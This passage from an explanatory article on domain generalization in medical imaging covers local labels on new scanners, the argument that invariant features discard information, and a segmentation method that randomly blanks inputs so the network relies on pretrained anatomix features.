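Labelled examples from the new scanner helped more in the liver experiment. Adding 40 examinations from the first scanner raised the forest's AUC for detecting substantial fibrosis on that scanner from 0.566 to 0.773. The gain for cirrhosis on the third scanner was smaller, from 0.533 to 0.595. Local labels also helped to set the cut-off score. At the default cut-off, the neural network classified cirrhosis on each unseen scanner only as accurately as a rule that labels every patient cirrhosis-free. On the second scanner, choosing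 the cut-off with local labels raised accuracy from 39% to 74%.

The dataset was small, and none of the tests was entirely independent because the researchers had used the third scanner to check earlier versions of their models.

### Why invariance is not enough

Features are invariant if they stay the same when the scanner or hospital changes. Diaz, Golland and colleagues (2026), in *Why Invariance is Not Enough for Biomedical Domain Generalization*, argue that a model limited to such features throws away useful information. Let Y be the correct answer, S the invariant features and X the original image. Their argument assumes that X contains some information about Y that S lacks, even if the relationship between X and Y varies between hospitals. At any hospital e, it then follows that

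Hₑ(Y | S, X) < H(Y | S)

where H is the uncertainty that remains about the answer. The best possible model that uses both S and X therefore beats the best possible model that uses S alone.

The inequality is correct, but the best model that uses both may differ between hospitals. In the shadow example, a model that also recognised the hospital gave correct probabilities at A and B but not at a third hospital. The inequality therefore shows what a model loses by ignoring information that varies between hospitals, but it does not guarantee that a model trained elsewhere can use this information safely.

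Diaz and colleagues give a segmentation network both the original image and features from anatomix, a network pretrained entirely on simulated images. If they simply combine the two, the segmentation network relies too heavily on the image, because the image works so well on the training data. So they blank out a random selection of the inputs at each training step, which forces the network to use the stable anatomix features whenever the image is missing.

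On validation scans of the prostate, the overlap with expert outlines was 83.7 out of 100 with the stable features alone. Adding the image raised it to 84.5, and blanking half of the inputs raised it to 87.2. In the main test on prostate scans from new sites, the method scored 84.7, compared with 83.0 for a network that used only the image. When trained on five patients, the method scored 64.2 and the image-only network scored 27.8. The extra features added 26% to training time and 8% to running time in an experiment on brain tumours.

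All of these tests involved outlining structures. In a diagnostic task where the hospital predicts the disease, the original image would also give the network the site signal. Random blanking would make the network learn from the stable features too, but the network could still use the site signal whenever the image was available.
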